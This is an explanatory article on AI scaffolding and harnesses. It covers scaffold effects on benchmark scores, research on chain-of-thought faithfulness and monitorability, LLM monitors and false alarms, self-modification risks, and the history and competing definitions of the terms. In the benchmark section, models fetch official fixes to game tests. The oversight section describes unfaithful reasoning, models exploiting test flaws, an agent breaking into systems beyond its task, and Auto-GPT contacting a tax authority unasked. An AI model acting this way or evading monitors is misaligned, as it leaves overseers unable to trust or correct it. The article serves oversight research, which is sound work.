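Testing every model in one standard scaffold can favor the models that the scaffold suits. If Li and colleagues had tested Claude and GPT only in Pi, they would have concluded that GPT was far better at command-line work, while testing only in OpenHands would have put Claude slightly ahead. But if each vendor chooses its own scaffold, the result measures the vendor's engineering as well as its model. ARC Prize defended a standard scaffold as fairer when OpenAI published its July results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now reports both of its setups separately and labels each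 result, so readers can see how a model performs under common conditions and how it performs as its maker intends people to use it.

To reproduce a result, a reader needs to know the versions, time limits and network access as well as the scaffold's name. In Liu and Han's early runs, with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

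They also recommend publishing a rerun alongside any claimed difference between scaffolds. With 45 tasks, they would detect a real 13-point gap only about half the time, so small benchmarks can't settle most disputes about scaffolds. Starace suggests running at least one alternative scaffold to check whether a score depends on the original one. Both checks add to the cost of testing, which was already between $17,000 and $50,000 for a single GPT-6 Astra result on ARC-AGI-3.

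## Whether scaffolding makes AI systems easier to oversee

In 2023, soon after Auto-GPT appeared, some people working on AI safety argued that scaffolded systems would be easier to supervise than a single network trained to do everything. They reasoned that if most of a system's ability came from a scaffold around a modest model, people could read its plans and messages as text, check each step, and replace any part that went wrong.

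### The argument of 2023

The argument depends on where a system's *agency*, its tendency to pursue goals, comes from. A model trained only to continue text has no fixed goal, but it can come to act like an agent in three ways. It can imitate an agent described in its training text, further training can reward it for getting results, or a scaffold can give it a goal, prompt it for a plan and carry that plan out.

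Supporters of scaffolding worried most about training models for results. Such training favours whatever works, and developers can't tell from the weights what goal the model has acquired. In a scaffold, the goal and the subgoals that one model call passes to another are written in prompts, which people can read and edit. Nobody can see inside the individual calls, but each does a small job that involves little pursuit of goals.

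On this view, developers could still fine-tune a model to answer honestly and accurately, but should not fine-tune it to be effective at long tasks in the outside world. They should also be wary of searching through many scaffolds for the one that scores highest on a fixed set of tasks, because that scaffold might pursue the tasks in ways that its messages don't state. Combining agency from training with agency from scaffolding would also be risky, because a model that had already acquired goals in training might have a reason to misreport its thoughts.

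The main example in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), is Smallville, a simulated town whose characters run on GPT-3.5. A program stores each character's observations, conclusions and plans as sentences, and the model uses the relevant ones to plan the next day. One character, Sam Moore, wakes up planning to run in a local election and spends the day asking for votes. An observer can explain his behaviour from his stored goals and beliefs, much as they would explain a person's.

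Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents avoid some well-known failures of training. In the game CoastRunners, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along a race course learned to circle in a lagoon and keep hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. A developer could tell a language agent to win the race. In another game, where the goal was to collect apples, an agent learned to collect shields as protection from monsters and kept collecting them when there were no monsters. A language agent can store "collect apples" as its goal and treat shields as a means to it.

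They start from another philosopher's estimate of the chance that people lose control of a human-level AI, with catastrophic results:

```
0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10
```

The factors are the probabilities that safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones, that some systems encounter situations that lead them to seek power, that this power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity, and that the result counts as an existential catastrophe. Each probability is conditional on the earlier events. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the rise of language agents should lower the overall probability about tenfold. A reduction this large requires that advanced AI takes the form of language agents and that their stored text determines what they do.

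### Whether the text records the reasoning

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. By 2023, experiments had already given reason to doubt that models' reasoning is faithful. The models tested justified biased answers without mentioning the bias, and they often gave the same answer after an experimenter cut their reasoning short or added a mistake to it.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether a scaffold could help. They gave a model closely related to Claude 1.3 a total of 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model used three methods:

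- With an ordinary chain of thought, it reasoned step by step in one call.
- With *chain-of-thought decomposition*, it wrote subquestions and answered them, still in one call. Here it would ask when each band formed and answer 1996 and 2004.
- With *factored decomposition*, the scaffold sent each subquestion to a separate call that did not include the original question. A last call received the original question and all the subanswers.

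| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake entered the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The model never mentioned the user's suggestion in its reasoning, even when its answer followed the suggestion. It lost 16.6 points when the prompt contained solved examples but no written reasoning, so reasoning within a single call made it easier to sway. Factored decomposition helped because the calls that answered the subquestions never received the suggestion. This protection comes from the scaffold and does not depend on the model disclosing what influenced its answer. The last call did receive the suggestion, which probably explains some of the remaining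 loss.

Separating the calls lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with an ordinary chain of thought. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, which is similar to a problem Ought's judges had. The tests of faithfulness are also indirect. If adding a mistake to the text changes the answer, the model was using the text, but it may have been using something else too. Another test, in which every solved example in the prompt had the answer "A", showed no clear difference between the three methods.

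Reasoning models gave a new reason to hope that oversight would become easier. Their training mostly rewards the final answer, so it puts less pressure on the chain of thought to look good than on ordinary output. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argues that a monitor might learn from the chain of thought because models need to think out loud on hard enough tasks and tend to do so even when they don't need to.

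The second reason is the structure of a transformer. While it produces one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To do further work on a result from a late layer, the model has to write a token and read it back. A long series of steps that depend on one another must therefore pass through the text. This is also why the students in Gai and colleagues' theorem could avoid the theorem's limit by writing a much longer chain.

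This argument shows that the text must contain some of the relevant reasoning, but not necessarily all of it. Korbak and colleagues call chains of thought incomplete records and warn that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety. They still recommend monitoring as an extra layer of protection, because models have often stated that they were about to exploit a flaw in a test.

Readable text is also easy to mistake for faithful text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores *legibility*, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage*, whether the reasoning includes everything needed to reach the output. A chain of thought could score well on both without reflecting how the model reached its output, so the paper treats faithfulness as a separate property. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides successful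 monitoring into five conditions that must all hold. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about 77% of the time.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning showed. But in November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase that control.

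Training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its output. Monitoring improved for three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and for models without this problem. The method needs no labelled examples. It also uses no monitor during training, so it does not teach the model to satisfy a particular one. However, reasoning can predict an output well without including every reason for it.

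### Whether ability stays in the scaffold

The 2023 argument assumed a model with limited abilities that relied heavily on its scaffold. Since then, training has moved much of the scaffold's work into the model, and the final model in iterated amplification would leave no transcript.

Visible reasoning within a call could have made up for some of this loss. But frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Wang, Low and colleagues found that this ability improves with some changes to a model's architecture and with better pre-training, as measured by *perplexity* (lower when a model predicts text more accurately). They call their measures imperfect proxies, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

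The link with pre-training is a serious problem for the argument, because a developer can weaken oversight unintentionally by building a better model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks every leading laboratory to publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning.

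Korbak and colleagues, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that models would need to reason in visible text for fewer tasks, and asked developers to publish monitorability measurements with each model. In September, Constantin (2026) reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra reasoned less in visible text.

Supporters of scaffolding expected this kind of pressure even in 2023. General methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten hand-designed systems, so training a whole system for results might produce one that works better than a readable scaffold but has internal messages nobody could follow. Supporters replied that an automatic search could be limited to readable designs, and that people might accept some loss of efficiency to keep systems readable.

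Automated scaffold design now partly supports that reply. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine search for high-scoring scaffolds, which is close to what the 2023 argument warned against, but the scaffolds they produce are still code that people can read. When one tuned scaffold did badly on questions from bank customers, Kim, Seo and colleagues traced the failure to a rule that chose the wrong prompt. They could not have found a comparable fault by reading a model's weights.

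### Whether checking each step reveals the whole

A supervisor who approves every step may still miss what the steps add up to. Obfuscated arguments show this for chains of reasoning, and the same can happen with actions, even without any attempt to mislead. *Scaffolded LLMs* (Fowler, 2023) repeats Dan Neidle's account of asking Auto-GPT to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes. By his account, the program found some and then tried to report them to the UK tax authority. Searching, making a list and contacting the authority are each reasonable, so a supervisor would have to compare the last step with the original request to see that nobody had asked for it.

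A scaffold can make that comparison possible by giving a monitor the request and the full history. People can't read everything that agents write, so the monitor is now often another language model, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. The monitor may review the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both.

Long tasks make false alarms a problem. In Liu and Han's tests, one model took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of that length is

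```
1 − 0.99¹⁴¹ ≈ 0.76
```

Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms is hardly usable if a person has to investigate every alarm. It may be good enough if the scaffold responds to an alarm by asking the model for a different action, which takes little effort.

### Readable parts and self-modification

Fowler accepts that messages in ordinary language are good for safety, but raises three concerns about relying on them.

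One problem is that people and models may understand the same words differently. For example, certain odd strings of text made some GPT-3 models behave unpredictably, although later models don't. Harmful text in the training data might also give an innocent-looking phrase an unexpected effect. Fowler spent a few hours looking for such a phrase in a simple scaffold and found none that a casual observer would miss. Ordinary ambiguity, as in the tax story, seems to be a more common problem.

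Open-source development is another concern. Anyone who can write English can adjust a prompt, so many people can improve a scaffold and pass it on. They will tend to copy the versions that work best at tasks such as making money, whether or not those versions are safe. Fowler suggests, more speculatively, that this process could favour systems that are good at getting people to copy them.

The third concern is that a design people find easy to understand and change is also easy for the system itself to change. An AI that consisted only of a neural network would have to work out how its billions of weights produce its behaviour before it could redesign itself. A scaffolded system might only have to edit a text file containing its goal, or move its memory to a larger database. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by rewriting its own scaffold, which supports the premise that a system can easily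 change its scaffold, though its designers built it to do so.

One reader of Fowler's post agreed with nearly all of this but was still fairly optimistic. The reader thought that goals written in plain language and separate checks on each plan gave scaffolding a large advantage over other routes to advanced AI, and that a hidden plan would be hard to continue in a new call that received none of the earlier conversation. The last point is weaker for current agents, which carry long histories, notes and summaries from call to call.

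In another exchange, Fowler imagined a system that runs short of memory and starts storing its own notes in the database meant for logs. A reader replied that developers can easily prevent this by denying the system access to the logs and making every use of memory an explicit step in the scaffold's code, but that they still have to make the effort. The same answer applies to self-modification. A system can edit its goal only if it can write to the file that holds it, and that permission is set outside the model.

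### Records, permissions and separate calls

Every action passes through the scaffold, so it can record each request, the command run in response and the result, even if the model wrote down no reasons. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its "actions, outputs, and other available evidence", so a chain of thought is only one of several sources of evidence.

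The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. Logs of actions are most useful for monitoring and investigation. They are less useful for audits because they show only what the model did in the tests, whereas visible reasoning can reveal a worrying aim before the model acts on it. Logs also can't fully replace visible reasoning in the other two stages, since a log may show that an agent deleted a folder but not whether it misread the request. Taylor and colleagues found that many properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

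Permissions depend even less on understanding the model. A scaffold can block an email until someone approves it, whatever the model's reason for sending it. Using separate calls similarly limits the information each call receives. Factored decomposition, for example, kept the user's suggestion out of the calls that answered subquestions. Cognition's code reviewer also works from a separate context, so the writer's explanation of the code cannot influence the review.

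Replacing a part of the system is easy, as argued in 2023, but the effects are hard to predict. A company can put a new model into its scaffold and keep the same logs and permissions. But Gringras found that the same scaffold can affect two models in opposite ways, so the company has to repeat its safety tests.

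## How the word spread and what each community means by it

Claims that scaffolding makes AI easier to oversee or adds ten points to a pass rate are hard to assess without knowing what the word covers. Some people use it for everything outside a model's weights, while others leave out prompts, tools or even the loop. The confusion comes partly from the word's history, which began in research on how children learn. AI researchers used it in at least two other ways before it came to mean the software around a language model.

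### From tutoring to Auto-GPT

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) used "scaffolding" for the help an adult gives a young child with a task such as building a wooden pyramid puzzle. The adult takes over the parts the child can't yet manage, so the child can concentrate on the rest. *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* (Stone, 1998) lists the six kinds of help the 1976 paper identified: getting the child interested, simplifying the task, keeping the goal in view, pointing out important features, controlling frustration and demonstrating a solution.

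The adult wanted the child to understand the task as well as finish it, so a child should need less help each time. In a related 1978 experiment, 32 three-year-olds were taught to build a block tower. Children later did best alone if their instructor had adjusted the help to their success with each piece. But the experimenters had not measured the children's ability beforehand, so Stone considers the result ambiguous.

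Educators later linked the word to the theories of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who never used it. They also applied it to classroom routines and to features of educational software, most of which could not assess learners or adjust to them. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) complained that the concept had become so broad that its significance was unclear.

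Aréchiga, DeCastro and colleagues used the word differently in *Better AI through Logical Scaffolding* (2019). Their *logical scaffold* is a formal statement that must be true whenever an AI component works correctly, although the component can satisfy it and still be wrong. For example, a self-driving car's vision system should never report a mailbox crossing the road. Testing each output against such a statement is much like what a modern scaffold does when it checks outputs, but the researchers also proposed using the statements during training, which changes the weights.

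AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, describes the word's origin in AI as unclear and cites PromptChainer, a 2022 paper by Wu and colleagues, as an early use for language models. The date is right, but PromptChainer uses "scaffolds" to mean aids for the person building a prompt chain, which is closer to the word's 1976 sense.

After Auto-GPT appeared in the spring of 2023, people needed a name for programs built around language models. Some called the models "agentized", but others preferred "scaffolded" because not every such program is an agent. For instance, a program that summarises a book in many calls has no goal of its own and takes no actions in the world. The word soon spread to policy work. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a paper on tracking where and how people use agents, defined it, and the first *International AI Safety Report*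 (Bengio, 2025) included it in the glossary.

### Rival definitions

The table compares these definitions with two from 2026, in the second edition of the safety report and in Hugging Face's glossary.

| Source | What scaffolding is | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISafety.info | Code built around a language model to extend its abilities | Tool use, search, models that exchange messages | Usually fine-tuning and changes to activations |
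| Chan and colleagues | Any method of structuring calls to an AI system that helps it pursue goals | Extra prompts, memory, tools, planning | Fine-tuning, which the paper mentions separately |
| Bengio, 2025 edition | Additional software around an AI system that helps it perform a task | A calculator, or software that guides the model to improve an answer step by step | Prompting methods, chains of thought and choosing among several answers, all separate items in another entry |
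| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | Additional software that helps models and systems perform certain tasks | A calculator | Nothing explicitly |
| Hugging Face | The layer around the model that defines its behaviour | System prompt, tool descriptions, parsing of outputs, management of context | The loop that calls the model, handles tool requests and decides when to stop |

The definitions disagree mainly over whether scaffolding has to be software. Three of them require code or software, but Chan and colleagues accept "any method", which could be a prompt or a procedure that a person follows. Their definition depends on goals instead, so it suits Auto-GPT, their main example, better than a program that only tidies the format of an answer.

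AISafety.info also defines a scaffold more broadly in a footnote, as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine (a step within a larger program). This definition would cover a book summariser as well as an agent.

### Scaffold and harness

Hugging Face published its glossary in May 2026, after one of its authors had asked people at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, what "harness" and "scaffold" meant and got conflicting explanations. The glossary defines the scaffold as what the model works from and the harness as what runs the model. In the earlier calculator example, the instruction to write `CALC(a * b)` would be part of the scaffold, and the loop would be the harness.

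*Harness Engineering* instead defines the scaffold as the structural code, including the loop, and the harness as the finished product that contains the scaffold. By this definition, mini-SWE-agent's short program is a scaffold, while Claude Code is a harness because it also has a user interface, a permission system and plugins. The two sources therefore disagree about whether the loop belongs to the scaffold or the harness.

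A third usage avoids the problem by calling everything except the model a harness. Hugging Face quotes Claude Code's documentation as an example: "Claude Code serves as the agentic harness around Claude." *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) sums this up in a formula that many engineers use:

```
Agent = Model + Harness
```

It even counts the choice of model and the settings that control randomness as parts of the harness. Gai and colleagues treat "scaffold" and "inference-time harness" as synonyms.

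Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, also argue for a single term. They point out that a scaffold, which developers assemble before the model runs, is hard to separate in practice from a harness, which operates during the run, because the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents. Claude Code, for example, loads a tool's full definition only once the model needs it.

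Instead of two layers, they propose eight components:

- planning and orchestration
- context and memory
- tools
- lasting instructions
- sandboxing
- permissions
- checks and records
- management of the running program, such as retries and time limits

They keep two components separate only if each can fail on its own. An agent inside a secure sandbox can still delete files it should have asked about, which is a failure of permissions. A cautious approval rule can't contain a program that has escaped its sandbox. If a company reports only that its agent has a "security layer", readers can't tell which of these failures is possible.

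Gertler and colleagues want developers to record these components alongside every result. They cite a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 mobile-app programming tasks (2%) in OpenCode and six (12%) in Cursor. They also cite one preliminary OpenAI test in which a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task fell more than 100-fold with the harness and system prompt used in products. They based the list of components mainly on coding agents and describe its use for other kinds of agent as a hypothesis.

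De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, tries to settle the word's meaning with a test. A system is an agent harness only if it has all four of these while it runs:

1. a loop of reasoning, action and observation;
2. tools through which the model can perceive and change its surroundings;
3. active selection of what enters and leaves the context;
4. at least one control that does not rely on the model's obedience.

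The calculator program has a loop and simple controls, but it fails the third condition because it never removes anything from the prompt. It arguably fails the second too, since a calculator changes nothing outside the program. The test is clear, but it excludes many simple programs that others would call scaffolds or harnesses. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) more cautiously presents its own description as a summary of current practice, because the concept is "still consolidating".

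### Other meanings and neighbouring terms

"Harness" is the older word. De Macedo traces it from an Old French term for armour and equipment to the straps that tie a horse to a cart, a meaning it had in English by the early fourteenth century. Programmers borrowed it for the *test harness*, the code that runs a program under controlled conditions. Machine-learning researchers use it in *evaluation harness*, the code that runs a system on a set of tasks and scores it.

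An evaluation harness usually wraps a whole agent, while an agent harness wraps a model. SWE-bench's harness is an evaluation harness. The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 has features of both, because it is part of a benchmark but also controls what information the model can keep from one move to the next.

In web development, "scaffolding" means generating the starter files for a project, such as its page templates, database code and tests. A programmer who asks a coding agent to "scaffold an app" wants these files rather than a program built around a language model. One reader of Hugging Face's glossary suggested "rigging" as a less overloaded name for the layer around the model.

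The educational sense also survives in work with language models. *An AI tool for scaffolding complex thinking* (Teixeira de Melo, Renault and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of prompts that make a model guide people through a difficult problem without thinking for them. The paper treats the model as the scaffold and the person as the learner, whereas most AI engineers would call the prompts a scaffold for the model. The pilot users included two teams who work with families of at-risk children.

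Several other terms overlap with scaffolding:

- A *cognitive architecture* is a design for a whole mind or agent, with parts such as memory, planning and perception. In systems built on language models, the model is one of those parts. The characters in Smallville have such an architecture, and its scaffold is everything in it except GPT-3.5.
- A *compound AI system* combines several components, such as models, search tools and ordinary code, or makes several calls to one model. It need not be an agent. The term covers the models and the scaffold together.
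- An *agent framework* is a library that a developer uses to build an agent, whereas a harness is a finished program that a developer works inside, according to *Harness Engineering*. LangChain is a framework in this sense. By the same rule Auto-GPT would be a harness, though Chan and colleagues call it a "scaffolding framework".
- An *orchestrator*, in Hugging Face's glossary, coordinates several agents that each have their own harness. In other writing, it is the lead agent that delegates to subagents.

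### Seven cases

Applying the definitions to particular cases shows how far they disagree. A *system prompt* consists of the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text, and *best-of-n sampling* runs a model *n* times and keeps the best answer. No source covers every case, so several entries below are inferences from the wording of the definitions.

| Case | AISafety.info | Chan and colleagues | Bengio, 2025 edition | Hugging Face |
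|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt that asks for a chain of thought | Probably not, since it is text and not code | Yes | No | Yes |
| A system prompt | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| A calculator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only its description |
| A trained habit of using tools | No | No | No | No |
| A memory database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the rules for what enters the context |
| Best-of-*n* sampling | Yes | Probably | No | No, because the harness makes the calls |
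| A person coordinating copies of a model | Unclear | Yes | No, since a person is not software | Unclear |

All four definitions exclude trained habits, but they differ on the other six cases. The broadest definition, which covers everything outside the weights that structures a model's calls and acts on its outputs, includes all six.

AISafety.info's definition leaves it unclear whether the person in amplification counts as scaffolding, because the main text requires code but a footnote allows "any structure". Another footnote connects scaffolds with HCH, in which people consult copies of themselves. These judgments are only about the wording of the definitions, not about whether amplification has enough in common with modern scaffolds to be called scaffolding.

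Small edits to a glossary can change what counts as scaffolding. The 2025 safety report had an entry for "inference-time enhancements" that listed scaffolding alongside prompting and methods of choosing an answer. The 2026 edition has no such entry, so best-of-*n* sampling, which is a method of choosing an answer, could count as scaffolding under its glossary because it is software that helps a model with a task.

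These differences can change what a test report means. Suppose a developer writes that a model failed a dangerous task "without scaffolding". Under the 2025 definition, the developer could still have asked for a chain of thought and kept the best of 64 answers. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, the prompt alone would count as scaffolding, so the same statement would describe a much weaker attempt to elicit the ability. The developer could remove the ambiguity by listing the prompts, tools and number of attempts.

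### Whether the metaphor misleads

AISafety.info explains the AI term by picturing the model as a building with structures around it. Builders remove scaffolding once a building can stand without it, so the image suggests that the model will eventually manage alone. Models can now do without some parts, such as the instruction to reason step by step, but even one that has fixed many bugs through Claude Code still needs software to carry out its file edits.

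Stone warns that a metaphor can be too strong, leading people to assume properties that aren't there, or too weak, missing properties that matter. "Scaffolding" has both faults when it refers to software around a model. It is too strong because it implies that the support is temporary, and too weak because builders' scaffolding only holds things up, while a software scaffold also selects the model's input and carries out its requests.

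The educational sense fits even less well. Pea argues that scaffolding must include *fading*, a 1989 term for the gradual withdrawal of help. When the support stays, Pea calls the result "distributed intelligence", because the ability belongs to the person and the tools together. Most coding agents would fit that description. The closest AI counterparts to a tutor's scaffolding are training methods such as SkillScaffold and iterated amplification, which aim for a model that can later work without the help.

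The metaphor works better if the building stands for the work rather than the model. A bug fix stays in place after the coding agent stops, but the agent needs the same scaffolding again to fix the next bug. Stone notes that builders also need the same scaffolding for each similar building, whereas a child should need less help each time. A model with fixed weights is more like the builders than the child in this respect.

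"Harness" does not suggest anything temporary, but it does imply that all the power comes from the model. De Macedo compares the model to a draught horse, which has plenty of power but needs straps to direct it. Yet one of the scaffolds written for GPT-5.4-mini scored well without using that model for any answers. *Externalization in LLM Agents* attributes agency to the model and its surroundings together, which fits that result better.

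In 2023, a critic raised a more basic objection to the phrase "scaffolded LLM" (large language model), comparing it to calling an ordinary program a "scaffolded system call". A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for instance to open a file. Nearly every program makes such requests, but nobody names programs after them, because they are a small part of what the program does. On this view, software that calls a language model is an ordinary program that uses an unreliable component for some steps.

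The objection applies to systems in which ordinary code organises most of the work, such as the question-answering program that Schlag and colleagues built around OPT-175B. It is less convincing for mini-SWE-agent, where the model chooses almost every step.
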